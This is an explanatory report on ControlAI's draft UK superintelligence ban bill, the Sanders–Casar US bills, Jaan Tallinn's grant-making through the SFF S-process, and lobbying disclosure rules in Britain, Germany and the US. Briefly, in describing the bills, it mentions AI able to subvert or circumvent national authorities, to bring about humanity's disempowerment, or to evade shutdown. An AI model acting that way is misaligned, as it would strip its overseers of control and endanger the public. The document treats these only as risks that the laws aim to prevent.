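Sobel announced his own bill in July 2026 and introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP can introduce such a bill with only a title and a brief summary, and the full text may come later. ControlAI's draft is therefore the best guide to what the law would do.

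ControlAI had a complete draft of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with 42 clauses, by May 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police). The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted an almost identical definition in September, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

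Many AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but these thresholds go out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. Defining superintelligence by the danger it poses avoids this problem. This definition also refers to what a system can do, so prosecutors would not have to wait for the system to cause damage.

But the bill's definition is hard for developers to apply. A company can't test a model it hasn't built yet, and it may not know whether its next one could defeat the police or the army. The definition could also include systems that few people would call superintelligent. A specialised hacking system that could disable military networks might qualify, even if it was useless at everything else. ControlAI has elsewhere defined superintelligence as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and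 a system could meet the bill's definition long before it reached that level.

### The rules on precursors

The draft deals with this uncertainty by regulating what it calls precursors, things that bring superintelligence closer. It divides them into resources, skills and accelerants.

| Precursor | What ministers would have to include | What the law would do | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make major suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what; make all suppliers report suspected offences | Civil penalty with no stated maximum |
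| Skills | An AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people into causing harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technology, without meaningful human control | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills | A fine that ministers would set later; up to life imprisonment for improving a skill deliberately |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Ban it | Up to life imprisonment |

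The rules on skills and accelerants would affect AI companies well before they built anything superintelligent. A company could not let AI systems run its research on their own, but it could still use them to help as long as people approved the aims, designs and methods before each important stage.

Companies could also break the law without meaning to. If a company's work had substantially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else to do so. To convict, the court would still have to find that the company had failed to consider this risk properly or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

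Neither a beneficial purpose nor a company's compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence. The responsible scaling policies that ControlAI campaigned against in 2023 would therefore provide no legal defence to this charge, the most serious one.

The draft only partly supports Miotti's public assurance that AI development for defence would continue under a ban. It applies to the government as well as to companies, and its list of dangerous skills includes designing or modifying weapons and drones without meaningful human control. The armed forces could keep developing AI tools that people direct, but anyone who deliberately made an AI system better at designing weapons by itself would risk life imprisonment.

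A company that developed superintelligence could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The court would also have to confiscate its models, data, code and equipment and, in most cases, have them destroyed. Inspectors could test a company's systems without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. NC12 contains a similar power over data centres.

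Under the draft, ministers would need parliament's approval to add to the list of dangerous skills, but they could set the precautions, and the fines for ignoring them, through regulations that take effect unless parliament objects. They would first have to publish their reasons for thinking the precautions adequate and no stricter than necessary, and then review that assessment at least every six months.

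The May version also contained mistakes. For example, the clause on fines for ignoring the precautions refers to the subsection about ministers' reviews instead of the one that creates the offence. This would be easy to fix, but it matters in a criminal law.

### The duty to seek a treaty

A British ban would cover projects that did a substantial part of their technical or organisational work in Britain, even if their computers were in another country. This would probably include much of Google DeepMind's work, since its headquarters are in London. The ban could not stop work that took place entirely abroad.

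For this reason, the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence worldwide. The agreement should include inspections and measures that countries could use to get others to join. Britain would have to host or co-host an international meeting of ministers every six months. The Home Secretary would report to parliament each year, and the first report would have to set out the government's aims for the negotiations.

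Parliament can require a government to seek a treaty but can't make other countries sign one. A government that disliked the policy could hold the meetings, publish the reports and achieve very little, though the reports would at least show parliament how hard it had tried.

The draft would also give the government six months from the bill becoming law to make emergency plans in case someone developed superintelligence in Britain or abroad. The government would have to rehearse these plans every six months.

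### Seventy signatures for a ban

On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to pursue an international agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. ControlAI published the letter.

The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). John McDonnell, who had supported NC12, signed, as did the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The support is more impressive for its breadth than its size, since 70 people are only about 5% of the members of the two houses.

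The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's campaign statement is, because a lawmaker can want binding regulation, such as safety tests or licences, and still oppose a law that would send people to prison for developing superintelligence.

When Sobel announced his bill in July, he wrote that he had joined over 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulations, and did not claim that they supported a ban. He had distinguished less carefully between regulation and a ban in his earlier LabourList article, which quoted Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation and then proposed a ban as the way to keep it, although the promise he quoted does not mention prohibiting anything.

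In May, 93 supporters of the campaign statement sat at Westminster. At most about three-quarters of them backed the ban by signing the letter, which had about 70 signatories. The true share is probably lower, because some of the letter's signatories may never have signed the statement. Supporters who didn't sign the letter don't necessarily oppose a ban, since they may have missed the request.

### The government's refusal

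The government had already decided not to support the bill when Sobel introduced it, but it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The letter did not change the government's position.

The bill had very little chance without government support. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister, and few of these become law. The Commons debates them on a small number of Fridays each year and usually gets through only the first few on the list before time runs out. After that, a bill can go forward only if no MP objects.

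UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed Sobel's bill twelfth out of 28 for second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November. So low on the list, it was very unlikely to be debated, and the government had strong reason to make sure that someone objected. Even if nobody had objected, the bill would still have needed to pass its later stages in the Commons and then the Lords.

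Sobel's stated aim was more modest: he wrote in July that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Private members' bills often serve this purpose. Campaigners may wait a long time for a government bill, as the next King's Speech, in which the government sets out the laws it plans to pass, is not expected until late 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq.

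By the start of December Burnham was sounding more worried. He warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human input, and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". ControlAI's draft would ban this kind of automated research. Burnham instead proposed an international agreement on four principles, as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

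- People should be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI should serve the public good, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, which is part of what the letter had asked for. But none of the four principles would prohibit superintelligence.

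### The bills in Congress

In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, proposed a ban at about the same time. Their bills are S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would have to meet only one of them. The stricter definition, which is close to the British one, covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. The broader one covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

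That second definition is much broader, because it includes AI that is only as good as a person at many things. Courts might have to decide whether models already on sale meet it.

The Americans would also go further than Sobel by pausing all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department, with a board of expert advisers, was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The department would monitor the most powerful systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bills use a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, the same level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The sponsors' summary omits this figure and refers only to "advanced AI".

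Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them. The 20-year maximum is lighter than the British one, and Sanders and Casar compare it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sayer Ji, a critic of both bills who publishes as sayerji (2026), disputes the comparison and argues that US law punishes developing an atomic weapon with 25 years to life.

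Ji also claims that the words "can easily be modified" would favour companies that keep their models private over those that publish them. This is a reasonable concern for published models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it, and its developer could then be liable for what it might become. But he goes too far in suggesting that private companies would in effect be exempt, because the ban covers any system with the prohibited abilities and the summary includes no exemption from the pause for any company.

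The bills were unlikely to pass in 2026. Republicans controlled Congress, and the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI development, as Pinsent Masons pointed out.

### Who wrote the bills?

ControlAI wrote the British bill and says so openly. According to its website, Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the news service MLex named ControlAI as its author in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

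ControlAI had a smaller part in the American bills, and the evidence for it is less direct. Perrigo (2026) covered the British and American proposals together for TIME in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In passages that sayerji quotes, TIME reported that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", and Wired reported that its US division "provided input". Neither quotation identifies anything in the American bills that came from ControlAI. Those bills differ from the British one in the definitions, the penalties and the pause, which suggests that other people did most of the writing.

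Ji first claimed that ControlAI had drafted both bills, but corrected this on 9 November. He also withdrew a claim that the British parliamentary record did not disclose ControlAI's role. According to the correction, Sobel thanked ControlAI in the Commons "for its support with the Bill". The correction weakens Ji's argument, so he had little reason to invent it.

Ji still complains that neither sponsor disclosed in press materials who had written the text. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no outside group. Sobel thanked a group for its support, which is not quite the same as telling MPs that it wrote the bill.

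Other members have acknowledged ControlAI in similar terms. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate in January 2026 on an international moratorium on superintelligence, he thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Acknowledging such support is good practice, but it depends on the member remembering to do so. Someone who looked up Sobel's bill in parliament's list for 13 November would have found his party and constituency but no mention of ControlAI.

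California has a better system. An outside group can formally sponsor a bill there, as Encode did with SB 53, and the legislature's published analyses name the sponsors. Westminster could easily do something similar, for example by asking MPs to name any organisation that drafted a bill for them.

### Is outside drafting unusual?

Backbenchers often rely on campaign groups to draft their bills because, unlike government ministers, they generally don't have specialist lawyers to do it. ControlAI's authorship was therefore not "unprecedented", although sayerji reports that Wired called it that.

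The best-known British example is the climate bill that Friends of the Earth drafted for its Big Ask campaign. MPs from the three main parties presented it in 2005. The government eventually wrote its own bill, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill also began with campaigners.

The main danger of letting an outside group draft a bill is that the group chooses the definitions and MPs don't check them. An MP with a handful of staff is unlikely to work through 42 clauses on AI before signing a letter of support. In this bill, the wording could decide whether a researcher had committed a crime punishable by life imprisonment. A committee of MPs would normally examine such wording line by line, but a private member's bill doesn't reach a committee unless it gets a second reading.

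The climate example suggests that a government that decided to support a ban would have its own lawyers draft a new bill. ControlAI's exact wording would then matter less than its main ideas, such as defining superintelligence by the damage it could do and banning automated AI research. Ministers could also adopt one of these ideas without the others.

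## How does Jaan Tallinn choose what to fund?

Tallinn leaves most of the choice to small panels of invited evaluators, and a computer program turns their judgements into grant amounts. He helps select the evaluators, decides how much to trust each one and can change the result at the end. He also gives money outside this process, which makes his support for any particular group, including ControlAI, harder to trace.

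### From Skype to AI risk

Tallinn helped program Kazaa, a file-sharing service, and then Skype, whose sale in 2009 made him rich. Around that time he read essays on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the institute now called MIRI, that convinced him the danger was real. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, recalled that when they first met eight years earlier, Tallinn had finished with Skype and was wondering what to do next.

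Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, according to the centre's profile of him, and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute. SCAI lists past seats on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and the Estonian president's academic advisory board. In 2023 the United Nations appointed him to its own advisory body on AI.

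In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about this threat than any other technology investor, though he was far more obscure than Elon Musk. Tallinn has since become better known, and TIME magazine put him on its 2026 list of influential philanthropists, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

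Tallinn's money comes from Skype, from investments and apparently from cryptocurrency. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He said he invested "to displace money that doesn't care", but he thought he had failed to steer the technology towards safety.

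The way Tallinn calculated his minimum donations suggests that some of his wealth was in cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) committed him to minimum donations for the five years to 2024. For 2024 the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, which came to $42 million. This would be an odd promise for someone who owned no ether, because a rise in its price would increase what he owed without making him any richer.

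### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund publishes recommendations but does not hold or pay out money itself (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Other organizations make the payments, including Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company whose main client is Tallinn.

A round takes six to eight months. Applicants first need a Speculation Grant, a quick advance that guarantees their application will be considered. Either Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the "speculators" who approve these advances. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received an advance, so the speculators largely decide which applications reach the evaluators.

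The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, must at least skim every eligible application. They then estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. The benefit per dollar usually falls as the grant grows. For example, the first $50,000 might pay for a group's only lobbyist, and the fourth for a better office.

The program uses these estimates to distribute an imaginary budget. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the evaluators take turns, and on each turn the program gives money to the applicant that evaluator values most at that point. The evaluators look at the result, vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their estimates. The program recalculates until their last meeting, when the estimates become final.

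Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators, stating how much he values letting each one direct more of his money. He can then adjust individual grants.

### A worked example

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 to distribute in steps of $50,000. A research lab, a training course and a lobbying group have applied. Ana thinks lobbying is useless, and Ben thinks it is the best option. The table shows the value, in points, that each evaluator places on each applicant's first, second and third $50,000.

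| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 6, 3 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Training course | 7, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Lobbying group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 4 |

Ana and Ben take three turns each. An applicant's next step depends on how much it has already received from either of them.

| Turn | Evaluator | Best remaining option | Running total for that applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
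| 1 | Ana | Research lab (10) | $50,000 |
| 2 | Ben | Lobbying group (9) | $50,000 |
| 3 | Ana | Training course (7) | $50,000 |
| 4 | Ben | Lobbying group (8) | $100,000 |
| 5 | Ana | Research lab (6) | $100,000 |
| 6 | Ben | Lobbying group (4) | $150,000 |

The lobbying group gets half the budget, although Ana would have given it nothing. She can try to change Ben's mind between simulations, but she can't cancel his choice by entering a low number. If every grant had needed both evaluators' approval, the group would have received nothing. If the program had averaged their values, each applicant would have received $100,000.

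The funder can also change the outcome indirectly. If he trusted Ana more and gave her two turns for each of Ben's, she would fund two steps each for the lab and the course, and the lobbying group's grant would fall to $100,000. SFF's actual calculation is more complex than counting turns, but the funder's trust in each evaluator has the same kind of effect.

SFF intends the process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Since 2024 the process has also included a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's estimates, but in 2025 this accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

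Some grants have gone ahead even though other evaluators publicly objected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) marks a grant with an asterisk for each evaluator who wants to disown it. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had two asterisks and a recommendation of $667,000. The Charter Cities Institute also had two asterisks in the 2024 round, when evaluators recommended $119,000 for it, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

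This design helps campaign groups. Informed people disagree about whether campaigning works, so a panel that needed consensus would probably choose research instead. But the evaluator who most overrates a campaign can also decide whether it gets money. A bad research grant mostly wastes the money, whereas a bad lobbying campaign can annoy legislators and make things harder for other groups. SFF will also find it hard to learn from such mistakes, because it generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards.

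### How much Tallinn decides himself

SFF and the funder draw up the list of possible evaluators together. In 2025 the main panel had six evaluators. Four let SFF publish their names, and all four had some earlier connection with Tallinn or his giving. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares lead MIRI, which he has funded for years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used to run the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, and Labenz interviewed him in 2018. Tallinn is delegating to people close to the field, though they may well be good judges of it.

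SFF promises applicants new evaluators each year, but some return. Of the nine people it named in 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman had also served in 2024. Mowshowitz and Watson were on the Freedom track both years, a three-person panel whose job is to keep AI from concentrating power. A separate Fairness track looks for ways to help people who have little power.

SFF had expected the Freedom track to recommend $2–4 million in 2025, but the track's three evaluators recommended $13.99 million, almost as much as the six on the main panel. The Fairness track recommended $1.8 million, less than planned. Every panel could recommend any applicant, so a panel's name is a poor guide to what it funded. Tallinn's estimates help determine how much money each evaluator directs, and he made the final decision, so he must at least have accepted the imbalance.

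Tallinn has sometimes given much more than his evaluators recommended. In 2023 they recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, had already given the group $1 million on his own decision. SFF's rules explicitly allow this, and funders may also talk to evaluators outside the process as much as they like.

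Coefficient Giving works more like a conventional foundation. Its permanent programme staff each specialise in a field, look for promising groups, investigate them and propose grants for senior colleagues to approve. They can follow a grantee for years and compare its results with its promises before renewing a grant. But if the responsible staff member dislikes a group's work, the group has few other ways to get funding from Coefficient Giving. A group that SFF turns down can apply again the next year and may get a more sympathetic evaluator, but groups that SFF already funds can't count on keeping that support.

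### How much he gives

The totals in the table are sums of the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure comes from that round's results.

| Year | Total of the year's rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
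| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $20–40 million (planned) |

SFF's rounds up to 2025 total about $146 million. Longterm Wiki, an online database on AI risk, lists over $152 million in SFF giving since 2019, probably because it includes grants made outside these rounds. Most of the money is Tallinn's, though other donors have joined some rounds. The Future of Life Institute, for example, contributed about $1.5 million to the round in the second half of 2023. That round also included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process in which Tallinn was the largest donor.

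Tallinn's own figure for 2024 is much higher than SFF's. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he funded $51 million of grants that year, plus $2 million for administration and software. Part of the gap comes from timing, because recipients often get their money the year after SFF recommends it. The rest must have gone to causes outside SFF's 2024 rounds.

Tallinn's five-year pledge ended with 2024, so he no longer has a published minimum, but he has kept giving. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $10–20 million for its main panel and $2–4 million for each of the other two. It added three new rounds of the same size for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement (technologies that improve people's bodies and minds). It expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November. The final sum could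 well exceed the plan, since the 2025 round went far over its $10–20 million estimate.

Demand for SFF's money has also grown. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that its funds were "getting ridiculously contested", and gave this as the reason for its new matching pledges, which pay out only if someone else gives too. Applicants who accepted a matching pledge got a boost in the evaluation. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, more than a quarter of the total.

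### How much goes to policy groups

Campaign groups receive a modest share of the money. The table shows what SFF's evaluators recommended in the 2024 main round and in 2025 for six American groups that press for AI laws.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
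| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | Not listed | $383,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | Not listed |
| **Total** | **$2,155,000** | **$4,913,000** |
| **Share of the round** | **11%** | **14%** |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the largest recommendation for any purpose in the 2024 round. In 2025 the AI Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls on AI and uses them to argue for regulation, had the largest of these six. Only the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, had a larger recommendation that year, at $2,035,000.

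The share rises to about a third of the 2025 round, or $11.5 million, if it also includes a dozen organisations that mostly research policy or advise governments. The largest of these grants went to a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation ($1,022,000), the Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000) and the Centre for the Governance of AI ($756,000). Adding the AI Futures Project would bring the share to 39%. Which organisations to include is a matter of judgement, but on any of these counts most of the money went to other work.

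MIRI's recommendation grew thirtyfold between the two years, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's fell by more than half. Almost all of MIRI's 2025 money came from the Freedom track, which recommended $1,561,000. The main panel, which included two of MIRI's leaders, recommended $46,000. Nearly all of Encode's recommended funding also came from the Freedom track. A campaign that depends on one or two enthusiastic evaluators may struggle to hire permanent staff, because those evaluators may not take part the next time.

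Tallinn has also funded campaigns for a pause, but on a small scale. In 2023 the grants from Lightspeed included $20,000 for PauseAI and a total of $118,900 for two other projects that sought a moratorium on advanced AI. Together these made up less than 1% of that round.

### What he wants governments to do

Tallinn was interested in regulation long before ControlAI existed. In 2019, Palladium published an interview with him headlined *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. Concentrated computing power here means the large collections of chips that developers need to train advanced AI. Governments can find and count chips and data centres more easily than software, so many proposals for controlling AI start with hardware.

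In 2024 SFF devoted a whole round to a related idea, recommending $4.1 million for work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", security features that could let outsiders check or limit how AI chips are used. Such chips would make an international agreement easier to enforce, because countries could verify each other's conduct.

His published priorities have also included liability laws, labelling requirements and committees with the power to veto AI projects. Labels would barely slow a developer, whereas a veto could stop a project if the committee was independent and willing to use it. These measures all differ from the outright ban on superintelligence that ControlAI demands, though someone could support both.

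SFF's grants don't directly show Tallinn's policy views, because the evaluators have their own opinions. In the same round, they have funded groups that want a halt to superintelligence and others that want much lighter rules. Tallinn has also given to the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of over $10 million set up with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

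### Does he fund ControlAI?

No published grant record confirms that Tallinn funds ControlAI. ControlAI is not on SFF's grant lists for the second half of 2023, the main round of 2024, or 2025. Neither Tallinn nor ControlAI appears to have published the amount, date or route of any payment. Descriptions of him as one of its backers may be correct, but they don't show whether he is a major or minor donor.

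ControlAI's absence from the lists is only weak evidence that Tallinn doesn't support it. It was founded too late in 2023 to have had much chance in that year's round. The lists also leave out some recommendations, and Tallinn makes gifts of his own, like the million dollars for Tegmark's group. Since 2024, SFF has also had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

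ControlAI's legal form may be another reason to look outside SFF for funding. SFF's 2026 rules require non-profits to be charities or to have a charity as their sponsor, and neither ControlAI's British company nor its American 501(c)(4) appears to be a charity. That would not necessarily have ruled out money from Tallinn, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also a 501(c)(4), received a $600,000 advance through Survival and Flourishing Corp. in 2023.

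Payment records may not name Tallinn, even for groups on SFF's lists. In 2024 the evaluators recommended $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already received $50,000 of it as an advance. That left $1,096,000, exactly what the charity Founders Pledge paid the center in 2025, according to Kindora, a database of American grants. Founders Pledge's payments to two other groups, MATS Research and the Safe AI Forum, also exactly match the unpaid part of their 2024 recommendations. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Tallinn's money very probably passed through Founders Pledge.

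## What must ControlAI disclose about its money?

ControlAI has to disclose very little about its money, because most lobbying laws cover who met whom rather than who paid. ControlAI says on its website that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. Of these countries, only Germany requires lobby groups to name their largest donors. The only donor listed in ControlAI's entry in Germany's lobby register is its own British company.

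### Lobbying registers in Britain

Britain's lobbying register, which parliament created in 2014, covers only consultants who lobby for paying clients. These consultants must register only if they contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head government departments. ControlAI's employees lobby for their own organisation and mostly meet backbench MPs and peers, so they don't have to register.

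ControlAI also says it has briefed the prime minister's office. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but a meeting with an adviser or a junior official would not normally appear on them.

Scotland has a stricter law, and ControlAI has supporters in the devolved legislatures. Organisations must report when their paid staff lobby members of the Scottish Parliament or Scottish ministers face to face, including by video call. Groups with fewer than ten full-time staff are generally exempt. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff during its first sixteen months of briefings, so it may have lost this exemption as it grew. The Scottish register records the date and purpose of each meeting but nothing about money.

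Foreign funding alone doesn't trigger a duty to register either. The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began in July 2025, applies to political work that a foreign government or similar body directs. Tallinn is Estonian, but a gift he makes as a private citizen falls outside the scheme.

### The British company

ControlAI's legal name in Britain is Secure Future Research Ltd, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Ji looked up its record at Companies House, the government's company register. The company was set up on 22 August 2023, about two months before ControlAI's first campaign, and listed its business as public relations and communications. Companies choose this description from a standard list, and it fits a campaign group reasonably well, though Ji treats it as revealing.

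Miotti and Eva Behrens control the company. Each has between 25% and 50% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. A third director, Nicolas Moës, resigned in November 2023. British companies have to identify anyone with more than a quarter of the votes or similar power over them. This rule doesn't require ControlAI to identify someone who paid for its entire budget but had no vote or say over its directors.

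sayerji reports that ControlAI files as a micro-entity, the smallest category in British company law, and that its accounts don't show its income, spending or funders. A company generally qualifies if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £1 million, assets of no more than £500,000 and no more than ten employees. Turnover normally means sales, so a group funded by donations could receive well over £1 million and still qualify. The short accounts are therefore lawful but poor evidence of how much money ControlAI has.

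If ControlAI raised the $50 million a year its leaders have asked for, it would probably have to publish much fuller accounts. The British company's staff and assets would grow beyond the limits for a micro-entity, unless most of the money went to its American organisation. Fuller accounts would show how much the company received and spent, but not who gave the money.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 includes a requirement for small companies to file profit and loss accounts, but the government has not brought it into force. Politicians have since become more worried about company money in elections. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted £42 million in company donations to parties and politicians in the year before the 2024 election, some of it from small firms whose accounts made the original source hard to trace.

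The Labour chairs of three parliamentary committees wanted the government's Elections Bill, expected in 2026, to tighten these rules. One of them, Emily Thornberry, proposed that companies should donate only from published profits. That would help to expose a shell company that gives money to a party, but it would not identify ControlAI's donors, because ControlAI receives gifts and spends them on lobbying.

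British law makes some political groups identify their donors. The think tank Labour Together had to declare donations because electoral law has special rules for associations of party members, and the Electoral Commission fined it for failing to declare £730,000 properly. ControlAI works with several parties and belongs to none. It would have to report large gifts for election campaigning if, in the year before a general election, it spent enough on material that could reasonably seem intended to influence votes. Asking an MP to sign a statement midway through a parliamentary term is very different from that kind of campaigning.

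### What MPs have to declare

Some information could come from lawmakers instead, because MPs must register outside earnings, gifts, foreign visits and other support above set values. A free 45-minute briefing is worth too little to require registration.

Whether an MP must register free drafting is harder to decide. MPs must register support for their parliamentary work worth more than £1,500, including help in kind, and a lawyer would charge far more than that to write a 42-clause bill. But ControlAI wrote the superintelligence bill to further its own campaign and then found an MP, Alex Sobel, to present it, so it is debatable whether he received a benefit. When Sobel thanked ControlAI in the Commons, he told other members about its support but not who had paid for the work.

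All-party parliamentary groups, which are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest, have separate rules. They often rely on a charity, company or campaign to run their meetings and write their reports. They must register outside benefits worth more than £1,500 a year, including this kind of help. If ControlAI ran such a group, the public would learn the value of its help but not who funded ControlAI.

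### The German entry

German law requires more disclosure. Organisations must register if they regularly lobby the Bundestag or the federal government, or if they make more than 30 lobbying contacts in three months. They must report their lobbying spending and main sources of income, and name any donor whose gifts exceed both €10,000 and 10% of the total donations they received that year. Groups could refuse to give some financial details until a reform took effect in March 2024.

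ControlAI's US organisation first registered on 19 January 2026, according to the Bundestag (2026), and updated its entry on 11 November. It received between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts from February to December 2025. The entry names one large donor, "Secure Future Research", which gave an amount in the same range, with no restriction on its use.

Other donors together gave at most €9,999, the difference between the top of the range for total donations and the bottom of the range for Secure Future Research's gift. Secure Future Research therefore provided at least 91% of the donations, and perhaps all of them.

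The register does not identify the donor to ControlAI's Washington organisation further, but it is almost certainly ControlAI's British company in London. The names match and the two organisations work together. The people who originally gave the money remain unknown because the British company does not have to publish its income.

Ji calls Tallinn ControlAI's "only publicly named funder", relying on reports in the Guardian and Wired that gave no amounts. The funder named in the German entry is not an outside donor, so the entry neither contradicts Ji's claim nor supports the idea that Tallinn is the main funder. ControlAI may have many donors whom nobody has named.

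The reported lobbying expenditure of zero covers only lobbying in Germany, so it doesn't rule out heavy lobbying in Washington. The gifts went to the US organisation alone, so they are almost no guide to ControlAI's total budget, most of which may have stayed in Britain.

ControlAI's entry still listed only Miotti as a lobbyist in November 2026, although the group had an employee in Germany by March of that year. Lobby groups must list staff who lobby in person. The employee may have left, worked for the British company or done work other than lobbying in person, but the entry does not show which.

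The register entry also makes ControlAI's aims sound mild. It describes the group's work as promoting safety standards, governance structures and oversight for advanced AI, and doesn't mention superintelligence or a ban. The only specific project it lists is "Safe AI development." A member of the Bundestag who checked the entry before a meeting could reasonably expect a discussion of technical standards.

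ControlAI's next annual update should include the first figures on its German work in 2026. The 2025 update is dated more than ten months after the year ended, so a member of the Bundestag may have to judge a campaign long before its costs are public.

### Lobbying reports and tax returns in the US

The main American law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires an organisation with its own lobbyists to register if it meets two conditions. It must spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and at least one employee must make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying. ControlAI's American staff have met members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices. One full-time lobbyist's pay and office costs would normally exceed the spending threshold.

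Registered groups report every three months on how much they spent, which issues they raised and who lobbied for them. They say whether they contacted the House or the Senate, but not which members they met. They also leave out what they spend on persuading the public, so ControlAI would not have to report the cost of its videos or the tools it offers people for writing to lawmakers.

These reports don't name ordinary donors, but the law requires a registering group to identify a foreign organisation that finances a major part of its activities. In 2025 Secure Future Research provided nearly all the gifts the US organisation received, so a full registration covering that period should name it. This would confirm the link between the two companies but wouldn't reveal who gave money to the British one.

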